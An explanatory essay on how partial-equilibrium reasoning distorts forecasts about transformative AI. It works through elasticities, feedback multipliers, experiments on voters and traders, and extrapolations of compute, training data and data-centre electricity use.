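# Partial-equilibrium reasoning errors in arguments about transformative AI

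## Partial and general equilibrium, and why the difference changes forecasts

Partial-equilibrium reasoning analyzes one effect or one market while holding everything else fixed. General-equilibrium reasoning lets all the connected markets and decisions adjust to one another. Economists associate the first with Alfred Marshall and the second with Léon Walras, and they still use both. For example, a partial-equilibrium analysis of a new metro line counts the minutes it saves for people who already live near its stations. A general-equilibrium analysis also includes the people who move there because of the line, the higher rents that landlords then charge, and the drivers who start using the roads once commuters switch to the metro.

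Arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) often use unstated partial-equilibrium reasoning. Someone projects data centres' electricity use forward until it exceeds what the grid can supply, or lists the tasks that AI can do and subtracts the corresponding jobs. Both arguments hold prices, wages, investment and policy fixed, even though they assume an enormous change.

The change at issue is usually transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the economy and society would be comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term comes from Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. It defines transformative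 AI by its effects and leaves its abilities open. A system could beat people at every test and still not qualify if firms adopted it slowly or if some other scarce input limited output. So anyone who predicts transformative AI is also predicting how the economy will respond.

Economists are far apart on that response. Published estimates of AI's effect on productivity span orders of magnitude, as Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, point out. Benjamin Verschuere and Angus Cameron, whose working paper ProMarket summarised, blame part of the spread on the way forecasters build their estimates for growth, jobs and prices: each in isolation, with no framework to reconcile them. (They also blame models that fixate on what AI can do now.)

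### Elasticities

Reconciling partial- and general-equilibrium forecasts depends mostly on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one percent change in another. If a bus company raises its fares by 10% and loses 3% of its passengers, the elasticity of demand is −0.3.

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input or task can replace another when their relative costs change. If a delivery firm runs 2% more vans per driver when vans become 10% cheaper relative to drivers, its σ is 0.2. Inputs with a σ below 1 are complements, which means they replace each other poorly and the scarce one limits output. Even if vans were free, the firm could deliver few extra parcels without more drivers, and it would spend a larger share of its budget on drivers.

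### One market worked through

Suppose a wave of data-centre building raises the demand for electricians by 30%, so employers would buy 30% more hours at the old wage. Suppose also that the elasticity of demand is −1, so each 1% rise in the wage cuts the hours employers want by 1%. In the first year the elasticity of supply is 0.5, because working electricians can do overtime but new recruits don't have time to finish an apprenticeship.

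If the wage rises by *p* percent, employers want (30 − *p*) percent more hours and electricians offer 0.5*p* percent more. The two match when 30 − *p* = 0.5*p*, so *p* is 20. The wage rises about 20% and hours rise about 10%.

Some years on, the apprentices have qualified and the elasticity of supply is 4. Now 30 − *p* = 4*p*, and *p* is 6. The wage is about 6% above where it started and hours are up about 24%. (These sums treat percentages as if they simply added. With constant elasticities the exact figures are a little lower: 19% and 9% in the first year, 5% and 23% later.)

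Starting from the same correct fact about demand, a forecaster who keeps the wage fixed predicts 30% more hours and no shortage, while one who keeps hours fixed predicts a 30% wage rise and no other change. The fixed-wage forecast is three times too high in the first year but only a quarter too high once the apprentices arrive, so the size of the error depends on which year is being forecast.

### The feedback formula

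A feedback is a response to a change that offsets it or strengthens it. One formula covers both cases:

**total effect = direct effect / (1 − f)**

The direct effect is what would happen if everything else stayed fixed. The feedback strength, f, is how many units the response adds for each unit of total effect. A negative f means the response reduces the total. Solving "total = direct + f × total" for the total gives the formula.

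The electrician example fits this formula. With a supply elasticity of 0.5, each extra 1% of hours requires a 2% higher wage, which reduces the hours employers want by 2%. So f is −2, and dividing 30% by 1 − f, or 3, gives 10%. With a supply elasticity of 4, each extra 1% of hours requires only a 0.25% higher wage, so f is −0.25, and 30% divided by 1.25 is 24%.

| Strength of feedback, f | Total effect as a multiple of the direct effect |
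|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |

An omitted response can therefore halve an effect or double it. As f approaches 1, the total effect grows without limit. At 1 the equation has no solution. Above 1, each round of response is larger than the one before, so the quantity keeps moving further from its starting point until something outside the equation stops it.

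The formula also shows where errors in f matter most. If f is really 0.95 and a forecaster uses 0.90, the forecast is half what it should be. An error of the same size on the dampening side, using −1.0 when f is really −1.05, barely changes the forecast. Claims about explosive growth or collapse tend to need an f close to or above 1, where a rough estimate isn't good enough.

f is the sum of all the responses to the same effect. A forecaster who includes an amplifying response of 0.5 but overlooks a dampening one of −1 will double the direct effect, when the correct adjustment is to cut it by a third. Adding one missing response to an argument can therefore make the forecast less accurate. f may also stay stable for modest changes but shift for larger ones, so an f measured on last year's economy is weak evidence about an industrial revolution.

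### Direction, size and timing

For any response that an argument leaves out, we should ask which way it pushes, how large it is, and whether it arrives in time.

People often identify the direction of an adjustment without estimating its size or timing. "The market will adjust" is usually true, but the adjustment could remove a tenth of the effect or nine tenths. Estimating the size requires an elasticity, or some other measurement that fixes f. Estimating the timing requires comparing the speed of the response with that of the original change. Large numbers of new electricians will eventually help, but too late for a builder who must open a data centre next spring. Some adjustments are so slow or so weak that a forecast of the final equilibrium is as misleading as one that ignores adjustment.

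### When other things may stay fixed

Holding things fixed is a legitimate method, and often the better one. It works when the market is small. A 20% price rise in something that takes 0.1% of household spending lowers what households can buy by about 0.02%, which is too little to noticeably affect other markets. The same rise in something that takes 30% of spending lowers it by about 6%, which changes what households buy everywhere else. The method also works over periods too short for the omitted response to have much effect. For example, next month's supply of electricians is close to fixed.

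The same test applies to a single firm. A bakery can treat the going wage as fixed when it hires one more baker, but a company that sold all the world's AI could not. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models such a monopolist, which anticipates that its hiring and output will change wages across the economy. The expression for what one more worker adds to its profit therefore includes two terms for changing wages that a producer facing fixed wages would leave out.

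Miles Kimball, an economist at the University of Colorado Boulder, defends the partial method on different grounds in his 2017 blog post *In Praise of Partial Equilibrium*. If any part of a general-equilibrium model is wrong, the mistake can distort an economist's conclusions about every other part. A partial model that takes observed prices as given can still be reliable when the economist doesn't understand large parts of the economy. Kimball's example is the equation that describes how households spread their spending over time, which should hold however firms organise production, provided the assumptions about households are right. He recommends partial models for learning how the world works piece by piece, and general ones for predicting what a policy would do once the pieces are known.

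That division of labour suits AI quite well. A study of how much faster programmers work with an AI assistant can and should hold wages and prices fixed. The mistake is to multiply the result by the number of programmers in the country and treat the product as a forecast. Transformative AI fails the small-market test by definition, and the short-period defence seldom applies because forecasts of transformative AI cover years or decades.

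### Evidence that people overlook equilibrium effects

Forecasters might be expected to allow for all this as a matter of course. Research on traders and voters suggests that many people don't.

*Expectations and Learning from Prices* (Bastianello and Fontanier, 2024) develops a theory of "partial equilibrium thinking" in financial markets. Suppose a trader sees Apple's share price rise without knowing why, guesses that better-informed traders have had good news, and buys. The guess is sensible, but the trader overlooks that other uninformed traders are making the same guess from the same price. Their buying causes part of the rise, so a trader who attributes all of it to news infers better news than there was.

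In this account, a higher share price discourages buying because the share costs more, which dampens the original change. It also encourages buying because it looks like good news, which amplifies the change. The equations reduce to the feedback formula above, where f depends on φ, the fraction of traders who are informed, and on how precise the news is. When the news is exactly as precise as what traders knew beforehand, f is (1 − φ²)/2φ.

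With 80% of traders informed, f is about 0.23, and the price moves only 3% further than it would if everyone reasoned correctly. With half informed, f is 0.75, the price moves twice as far as it should, and the uninformed infer news three times as good as the truth. At 45%, the price moves nearly four times as far as it should, and at 42%, more than twenty times. Just above 41%, f reaches 1 and the equilibrium becomes unstable. The traders make the same mistake in every case, so these differences come only from the share who are informed.

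A companion paper, *Partial Equilibrium Thinking, Extrapolation, and Bubbles* (Bastianello and Fontanier, 2023), examines why such feedback is harmless most of the time. In normal times informed traders keep a steady advantage and f stays low. A new technology removes much of that advantage, because even specialists can't grasp its long-term effects at once. The paper's examples include the railways of the 1840s, the radio and the car in the 1920s, and the internet in the 1990s. The feedback then strengthens, prices move away from fundamentals, and the bubble bursts as informed traders learn more. AI looks like a shock of this kind. Anyone who treats a rising AI share price as independent evidence about the technology may be relying on a price that other people pushed up by making the same inference.

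The evidence for this theory is mixed. Some of the experiments that Bastianello and Fontanier cite find people reading too much into market outcomes, and others find them reading too little. The theory also includes a stabilising response, in which more traders become informed when prices stray from fundamentals because information is then more profitable. This keeps the equilibrium stable as long as information is not too costly, though f can still come close to 1. The idea is not limited to amateurs. An earlier draft, *Partial Equilibrium Thinking in General Equilibrium* (Bastianello and Fontanier, 2021), cites Greenwood and Hanson's 2015 model of the dry bulk shipping industry, in which firms neglect how their competitors will respond.

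*The Demand for Bad Policy when Voters Underappreciate Equilibrium Effects* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster, 2018) provides direct evidence from a voting experiment with 768 students at Berkeley and Brown. Most of them began with a Prisoners' Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, although both would gain if both cooperated. After five rounds, many of the students voted on whether to impose a tax of 1 point on anyone who cooperated and 4 points on anyone who defected. The tax turned the dilemma into a Harmony Game, in which each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other player does.

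| Your choice and the other player's | Your points without the tax | Your points with the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 9 | 8 |
| You cooperate, the other defects | 3 | 2 |
| You defect, the other cooperates | 11 | 7 |
| Both defect | 5 | 1 |

Every figure in the taxed column is lower, so if behaviour stayed fixed, the tax would only reduce players' points. But players who follow their own interest end up with 5 points without the tax and 8 with it. The tax itself takes away 4 points, the change in a player's own choice adds 1, and the change in the other player's choice adds 6, for a net gain of 3.

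Players behaved close to what the theory predicted. When a computer randomly assigned the games to groups that had started with the dilemma, players cooperated 92% of the time with the tax and 16% without it. In the groups that voted, players who ended up with the taxed game averaged 7.74 points a round, compared with 5.90 for the rest. Even so, 53.6% of the first votes were for the untaxed game.

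The students' stated beliefs explain much of this. Those who had started with the dilemma expected the tax to raise cooperation by 35 percentage points on average, but the actual increase was 76. A player who intends to make the best choice in each game should favour the tax only if she expects an increase of more than 50 points. The students correctly expected cooperation to rise, but they underestimated the increase by about half, which was enough to reverse the vote.

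To test whether the beliefs caused the votes, Dal Bó and colleagues ran a further experiment with 192 students. Half saw real results from past groups in which cooperation was 50% in both games. The other half saw real results from past groups in which it was 17% without the tax and 83% with it. Support for the untaxed game was 76% among students who saw no difference and just under 42% among those who saw a large one. Attachment to the familiar does not explain the result either, since half of the students who had started with the Harmony Game voted to leave it.

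It is less clear who is prone to the error. Dal Bó and colleagues had their subjects play a number-guessing game that economists use to measure strategic sophistication, and the scores did not predict the votes. Nunnari, Proto and Rustichini (2024), in *Cognitive Abilities and the Demand for Bad Policy*, looked at cognitive ability instead and stressed what voters believe about their fellow citizens' abilities. That makes sense in this setting, because a voter can understand the tax perfectly and still reject it if she doubts that others will understand it.

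Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti (2026), in *A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy*, tried changing the policy instead of the voters. In their experiment, a tax of the same general type won only 27.5% support, although it would have made participants better off. They designed reforms with incentives that look attractive even to someone who expects nobody else to change. Adding such incentives to the tax raised support to 41.7%, and a reform built on them alone reached 70%. Most of the difference in support came from participants with biased beliefs.

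The participants were students playing for small sums, whereas AI forecasters are often specialists with data and months to think. Dal Bó and colleagues argue that their results probably understate the problem among ordinary voters, who face far more complicated policies, but they did not test professional forecasters. Experience did help in one version, where the students voted before each of five rounds and many of them saw the taxed game played. Support for the untaxed game fell from 50.8% to 28.3%. People judging transformative AI must do so before living through any of it, so they are more like the students at the first vote than at the fifth.

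## Extrapolating compute: chips, money and data

Many forecasts of transformative AI start from compute, the computing power that developers use to train, test and run AI systems. *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned from the research institute Epoch AI, gives the argument in full. The compute used to train the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and models improve fairly predictably as it grows. If the trend holds, training the largest models of 2030 will take about 1,000 times as much compute as training those of 2025. The biggest computing cluster of 2020 would have needed more than 3,000 years to train one of the 2030 models.

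Epoch AI checks investment, chips, data and electric power, and finds that none of them clearly stops the trend before 2030. Training runs grow four- to fivefold a year, while the total computing power of the world's AI chips grows only 2.3-fold. Runs can grow faster than the total because one of the largest uses about 2.5% of it, so each new run can take a larger share. At those rates, the share reaches 100% in roughly five to seven years. The trend could just about continue to 2030, but extending it to 2033 would require more chips than would exist.

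Training runs have also grown by lasting longer, and that has a limit too. Epoch AI found that training time has risen about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and accounts for about a third of all scaling since 2018. Runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a rival who starts later with better chips and methods will overtake them. If the trend continues, developers will reach that length around 2027, though the estimate ranges from 2025 to 2029. They could then keep scaling at the same rate by using more chips at once, but that would use up the available chip supply faster.

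### Two labs and everyone else

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) applies similar arithmetic to whole companies. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year up to then, and the world total tripled in 2025. Suppose that the two labs start with 20% and that both rates continue. If the world total starts at 100 units, it works out like this:

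| Years from the start | World total | The two labs | Their share | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 80 |
| 2.5 | 1,559 | 640 | 41% | 919 |
| 5 | 24,300 | 20,480 | 84% | 3,820 |

On these trends, the two labs would have all the world's AI compute after about 5.6 years. Other users would notice well before then. Their compute would grow elevenfold in the first two and a half years, then more slowly, and would start to shrink a little before the fifth year. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute and use much of it to choose advertisements and rank feeds, which Meta in particular depends on for its income. They are unlikely to give up that compute at today's prices, so the labs could stay on trend only by paying more.

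Anthropic has already bought some of its growth this way. In spring 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre built by its competitor xAI, and part of a second site, for up to $15 billion a year. That is more than it spent on all its compute in 2025, and Epoch AI suspects that the price includes a large premium.

The date when the headroom runs out is sensitive to the inputs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute of five leading developers in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same power. The central estimates total about 6.1 million, or about 38% of the world's 16 million. If all five developers quadrupled their compute every year, they would have all the world's compute in 3.3 years. Growth in the world total has also slowed, to 2.6-fold in the latest year as of November 2026, according to Epoch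 AI's *AI scaling*. At that rate, two labs that start with a combined 20% and keep quadrupling would reach 100% in under four years.

### Money and lead times

Once a lab's share of the world's compute stops rising, its compute can grow only as fast as the world's. For the lab's compute to keep quadrupling each year, the world would have to quadruple its production of computing power every year. AI chips give about 30% more computing power per dollar each year, so spending would have to roughly triple annually. Epoch AI more cautiously describes the required growth in spending as "more than doubling".

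Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that capital spending by the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres, will be $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. If spending doubles every year from $1 trillion in 2027, it will reach $8 trillion in 2030, about 7% of what the world economy now produces. If it triples every year, it will reach $27 trillion, or around a quarter. Epoch AI concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically. Anyone who extends the compute trend into the 2030s is therefore assuming the economic transformation they are using the trend to predict.

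That assumption could be right, because money also pushes the trend upward. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for the compute to build still better ones. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, reported that OpenAI's revenue had tripled in a year, to an annual rate of more than $40 billion in August 2026. Anthropic's rate rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and then more than tripled in a single quarter. By November, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

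The hyperscalers, who do most of the building, have less room to increase spending. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows their capital spending on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they need savings or outside money, and the pace of building depends on lenders and shareholders, whose confidence weakened when AI shares fell that autumn. If spending stopped growing, total compute would still rise for years, though more slowly, because each year's purchases add to the chips already running and new chips keep improving.

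Money also takes time to turn into computers. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year to its lead time, the wait between planning an AI project and deploying the result. Larger purchases depend on slower industries:

| What limits the lab | Size of its compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
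| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | about 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Lead times matter because investors don't know what the compute will earn. Most wouldn't invest a trillion dollars at once, so they expand in steps of perhaps tenfold and check the returns before the next step. Longer lead times mean a longer wait at each step, and the delays add up. In mid-2025 OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI puts the date around 2035 after accounting for longer lead times.

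The estimate is rough. Epoch AI says the effect could be half as large, and notes that xAI built Colossus in 122 days when one to two years is typical. There has been little sign of the slowdown so far. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, and Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But the longest delays in the table, which begin at $300 billion, haven't been tested yet. OpenAI would reach that level around 2028 if it kept tripling its spending.

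### Demand "at current prices"

The labs buy compute because customers want what it produces, and by spring 2026 demand seemed to exceed world supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla, compares the growth of demand and supply in tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. A token is about 0.8 of an English word.

To estimate supply, Emberson and Sevilla imagined every Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chip sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI compute, running a single model. They chose Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter Chinese model that anyone can download. A chip answering a request has to do calculations and move data in and out of memory, and whichever takes longer limits its speed. They calculated both times, allowed for some common techniques that overlap the two, and checked the results against 111 real test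 runs. The chips ran slower than calculated, so Emberson and Sevilla cut their estimate for a rack of 72 chips from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000.

The total came to 20 billion output tokens a second for requests of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million for requests of 128,000 tokens, a length that long coding sessions can easily reach. Capacity for a fixed model grows about 3.4-fold a year as companies install more and better chips.

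They had only proxies for demand. The number of tokens that Google processes has grown about tenfold a year, and so has an estimate for all providers by the technology newsletter Exponential View. They also estimated that the world's software engineers would use between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second if all those who use AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Apple or Meta. Existing chips could supply that easily for short requests, but only with difficulty for the longest ones.

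If demand grows tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, demand is almost nine times supply after two years. This partial-equilibrium forecast can't come true as stated, because nobody can use a token that no chip has produced. The token counts for Google and the other providers record actual use, so providers did supply ten times as many tokens, even though capacity for a model of fixed size grew only 3.4-fold. They must have had idle chips, served smaller models, or run their models more efficiently. Emberson and Sevilla say they don't know the mix of models behind the totals, and they think efficiency gains arguably made the growth possible. The tenfold growth is therefore partly a response to cheaper tokens, which makes it a poor measure of how fast demand would grow at a fixed price.

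Emberson and Sevilla describe their figures as demand "at current prices". Suppose that demand at the present price grew tenfold in a year while capacity grew 3.4-fold. The price would then rise until customers wanted only about a third as much (1/2.9) as they would at the present price. If the elasticity of demand is −1, the price nearly triples. At −2 it rises about 70%, and at −0.5 it rises to almost nine times its present level. A "crunch" could mean any of these, and Emberson and Sevilla do not estimate the elasticity in the newsletter.

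### What gave way

Epoch AI reported in May that the cost of renting an AI chip for an hour had risen about 30% since the start of 2026. Later readings are hard to interpret because different measures disagree. In mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), customers paid $2.74 an hour for an H100, while providers advertised a median of $3.53. The advertised price was about 29% higher, a gap nearly as large as the increase reported in May. Prices for newer chips were far higher and also moved inconsistently. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) listed the two chips at $9.52 and $10.85 an hour on 28 November, after their prices had moved in opposite directions within a week, even though the chips are closely related.

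A 30% rise in the price of chip time is much less than the tripling in the example above, so most of the adjustment probably happened elsewhere. Much of it was rationing. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that in late March 2026, heavy users of Anthropic's Claude began to hit their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes. Anthropic made sessions count more toward the limits at peak hours and stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. OpenAI began to close Sora, its video generator, while four million developers a week were using its coding assistant.

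Lennart Heim, a compute researcher who co-founded Epoch AI, told the magazine that the companies preferred to limit use so that everybody still got the experience, although he expected them to raise prices eventually. The flat monthly subscriptions help explain why they needed limits. A customer who pays $20 a month pays nothing extra for one more request, so a higher cost of compute doesn't discourage her from making it, and the provider has to discourage her some other way.

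A provider can also give a customer a smaller model. By default, ChatGPT matches the power of the model to the question, and Anthropic made its mid-sized Sonnet model the default. Heim compares using a powerful model for a simple question to asking Albert Einstein how to open a bottle of wine. The customer loses little when a smaller model answers simple questions, and the switch does not show up in a token count.

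Efficiency made the largest difference to cost. Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, but this has not reduced spending. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) attributes the growing bills to the Jevons paradox. When greater efficiency makes a resource's services cheaper, people use more of the resource. This is called a rebound effect, and it becomes a Jevons paradox when the extra use outweighs the saving. This probably explains part of the growth in spending, but people also use more AI because it can do more than it could a year ago. That would have increased use even at constant prices, so the growth in use overstates the rebound.

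The shortage spread to other markets. AI chips need a lot of memory, and Heim expected smartphones to cost more the following year because AI had driven up memory prices. Memory makers wanted to expand but lacked clean rooms, and the few firms that could build them had no free capacity. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, less than its customers wanted. Its caution is reasonable, since it would have to pay for a half-empty factory if demand fell short of forecasts. AI companies face the same risk when they order data centres. Supply therefore responds slowly even to a large price rise, much as it did in the electricians' first year.

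As of November 2026, the world's AI compute had grown 2.6-fold in the latest year, while its capacity for agentic work, in which an AI system carries out a long task in many steps, had grown 4.6-fold. The second figure uses an index, introduced in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, that includes memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic speed. Long requests depend heavily on memory, and the new chips seem to have improved most where agents needed it. A forecaster who used raw compute to estimate this capacity would have put it at little more than half its actual level. The May estimate of 3.4-fold was also too low for agents, though it used a different method and rested on a single model.

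The trend in these figures depends heavily on the starting date. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the world's AI compute had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a period that includes the rush for chips after ChatGPT appeared. New capacity grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees hints of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause between chip generations. Over four years, compute would grow about 119-fold at a rate of 3.3-fold a year and about 46-fold at 2.6-fold a year.

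### The data that was supposed to run out

The extrapolation of compute leaves out limits, but a well-known forecast about training data made the opposite error by leaving out the ways around a limit. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) found that training datasets were growing much faster than the supply of text to fill them. Their median estimate was that developers would use up the high-quality text, such as books, scientific papers and the better web pages, in 2024, and they thought this would almost certainly happen before 2026. Lower-quality text would last into the 2030s. The paper itself acknowledged that the forecast could be wrong because developers might learn to do more with less data.

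The forecast of demand was about right. The 2022 estimate of the high-quality stock was around 10 trillion tokens, and the largest training datasets had reached roughly that size by 2024, but by then the estimate of the stock had grown about thirtyfold. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the group's 2024 revision, estimates the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens (range 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion) and projects that developers will use all of it some time between 2026 and 2032.

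Two discoveries about how existing text can be used account for most of the change. Researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could train a model better than curated collections, which made the usable stock about five times larger. They also found that a model can train on the same text several times without much harm, which multiplied the stock by another two to five.

Growing demand for AI services, however, brings the data limit closer, an effect that a forecast based only on past dataset sizes would leave out. A developer with many customers saves money by training a smaller model on more text than would otherwise be efficient, because the smaller model costs less to run. Meta's Llama 3 70B used about ten times the normal amount of text for its size. If developers used five times the normal amount, they would exhaust the stock of text by 2027, and at a hundred times they would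 have exhausted it by 2025.

Since then developers have found substitutes for human text. The most important is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training process rewards the attempts that succeed. *AI in 2030* cites an estimate that, in training its R1 model, the Chinese company DeepSeek generated trillions of tokens of practice from tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems. Developers also train on text that other models have written. In early 2024 OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion tokens a day, or some 36 trillion a year, several times the 2022 estimate of the stock of high-quality text. Images, video and audio could enlarge the public stock tenfold or more, although it is unclear how much they help with text-only tasks.

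The 2024 revision had predicted that money would move this way. AI labs were spending far more on compute than on data, so they had plenty to redirect once data became scarcer. But a model has to run many times to generate its own training data, and a second model often has to grade that data. Part of the data shortage has therefore become extra demand for chips, which were already scarce.

How well compute replaces human data depends on the subject. In programming and mathematics, a computer can often check the answer easily, so σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, is high. Elsewhere a model may have to judge its own work, and *AI in 2030* raises the possibility that important skills lie outside what a model can generate from what it has already learned. For some subjects, the data has to come from the physical world. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, needed databases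 of structures that scientists had measured by experiment. In fields like that, a forecast that data will run short may still be right.

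## Electricity demand: forecasts of shortage and of plenty

More chips need more electricity, and experts have both overestimated and underestimated how much. In a May 1999 Forbes article, "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming", Peter Huber and Mark Mills projected that the digital economy would use half of the US grid's electricity within a decade. Data centres used about 2% of US electricity in 2010, according to slides from NASEO, the association of state energy officials.

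The comparison is slightly unfair, because Huber and Mills also counted office computers, network equipment and chip manufacturing. But Koomey (2026), in *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts*, estimates that all the world's computing used only about 6% of electricity in 2024.

Huber and Mills's sums appear in Mills and Lovins's *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (1999), which reprints the article and the quarrel that followed. They assumed that a typical PC and its accessories drew 1,000 watts, multiplied by the number of machines, and added servers and routers. That gave 8% of US electricity for the internet and 13% for all computing. Staff at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory replied that a PC and monitor used about 150 watts. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues there then examined the longer report behind the article. Their memo, *Initial comments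 on 'The Internet Begins with Coal'* (1999), cut the internet estimate by a factor of about eight. (Mills had defended his model with a 1995 federal survey, which attributed 4% of the national supply to computers in commercial buildings alone.)

Most of the forecast's error probably came from a wrong starting figure. A rise from 13% to 50% in ten years is 3.8-fold growth. If computing's share of electricity demand really started at an eighth of 13%, the same growth would have raised it to about 6%.

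Huber and Mills also left out the pressure that a larger electricity bill would put on devices to become more efficient. They knew that chips were improving but expected demand to grow faster than efficiency, whatever the size of the bill. Amory Lovins, an energy analyst at the Rocky Mountain Institute, answered that the trend towards efficiency would strengthen if digital devices used over $100 billion of electricity a year.

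In 2016 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's own forecasters made the opposite error. Their *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* found that data centres' electricity use had grown nearly 90% from 2000 to 2005, 24% in the next five years, and only 4% from 2010 to 2014. It projected a further 4% by 2020, from 70 to 73 terawatt-hours (billions of kilowatt-hours). Koomey, who co-wrote the report, explained the slowdown in *Surprise!: US data center electricity use has been growing slowly for years*. Nearly all the growth in server sales since 2010 had gone to very large data centres, which keep their machines busy and so need fewer of them.

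Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024) found in the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* that data centers' electricity use had exceeded all the 2016 scenarios by 2018. It reached 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of US electricity. The earlier projection stopped at 2020, and anyone who extended it to 2023 would have underestimated use.

Shehabi and colleagues say the 2016 scenarios missed the rise of AI. Electricity use by AI servers rose from under 2 TWh in 2017 to more than 40 TWh in 2023. But use by conventional servers also doubled, to nearly 60 TWh, so AI is only part of the explanation. The 2016 forecast in effect assumed that people would keep wanting computers to do the same kinds of work. It also relied on companies moving servers out of their in-house computer rooms, a saving they could make only once. Those rooms accounted for over 60% of servers' electricity use in 2014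 but little more than 10% in 2023, so few servers were left to move.

### The rebound effect

*Testimony of Mark P. Mills* (2025), written for Congress, draws a different lesson from this history, arguing that efficiency is "precisely why data power demands have risen". Mills writes that a smartphone with the efficiency of a 1984 computer would use more electricity than the building where he was testifying. More efficient chips made possible billions of phones and the thousands of data centres that serve them.

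Whether a rebound outweighs the original saving depends on the elasticity of demand. Let ε be its size without the minus sign. If efficiency doubles, each unit of the service needs half as much energy. If the price also halves, people use 2^ε times as much of the service. Multiplying the two gives:

**new energy use / old energy use = ½ × 2^ε = 2^(ε − 1)**

At ε = 0.5, energy use falls to 0.71 times its old level, because people use 41% more of the service, which offsets only part of the saving. At ε = 1, energy use stays the same, and at ε = 1.5 it rises to 1.41 times its old level, which is the Jevons paradox.

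Nobody seems to have published a good estimate of ε for AI services. The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that the power needed per AI task is falling at a rate unprecedented in the history of energy. Data centres still used 17% more electricity in 2025, but better models caused some of that growth, as they did with spending on AI.

It is hard to estimate ε from such trends, as the growth of compute shows. If the 30% yearly gain in computing power per dollar had caused all of the latest year's 2.6-fold growth, ε would be about 3.6. If ε is 0.5, the lower price raised demand by only 14%, and better models and new uses account for the remaining 2.3-fold increase. More efficient AI would use far more electricity if ε is 3.6, but less if it is 0.5. To distinguish between these values, economists would need to observe a change in price while the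 models' capabilities stayed the same.

### What electricity costs an AI developer

Many people in the industry regard electricity as the limit on AI. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, starts from the premise that electricity is the most binding constraint on US computing capacity. If that means electricity will become too expensive, we can check that claim against a few published numbers.

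According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, chips account for about 40% of an AI data centre's power, so a site needs about 2.5 kilowatts for each chip that draws one kilowatt. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) reports that Stargate, OpenAI's flagship site in Abilene, Texas, will cost well over $40 billion and draw 1.2 gigawatts (GW). That is about $33,000 per kilowatt, or $83,000 per chip, including its share of the rest of the site. The table spreads this cost over five years, with the site running at full power all year. The first column uses the average US household price of electricity, and the second uses half that price.

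| Yearly cost per chip | At $0.16 per kWh | At $0.08 per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Chip, equipment and building | $16,700 | $16,700 |
| Electricity (21,900 kWh) | $3,500 | $1,750 |
| Total | $20,200 | $18,400 |
| Electricity's share | 17% | 10% |

The real share is probably nearer 10%, since large users generally pay less for electricity than households do and the calculation leaves out interest and staff costs. Buildings last longer than chips, which pushes the share up a little.

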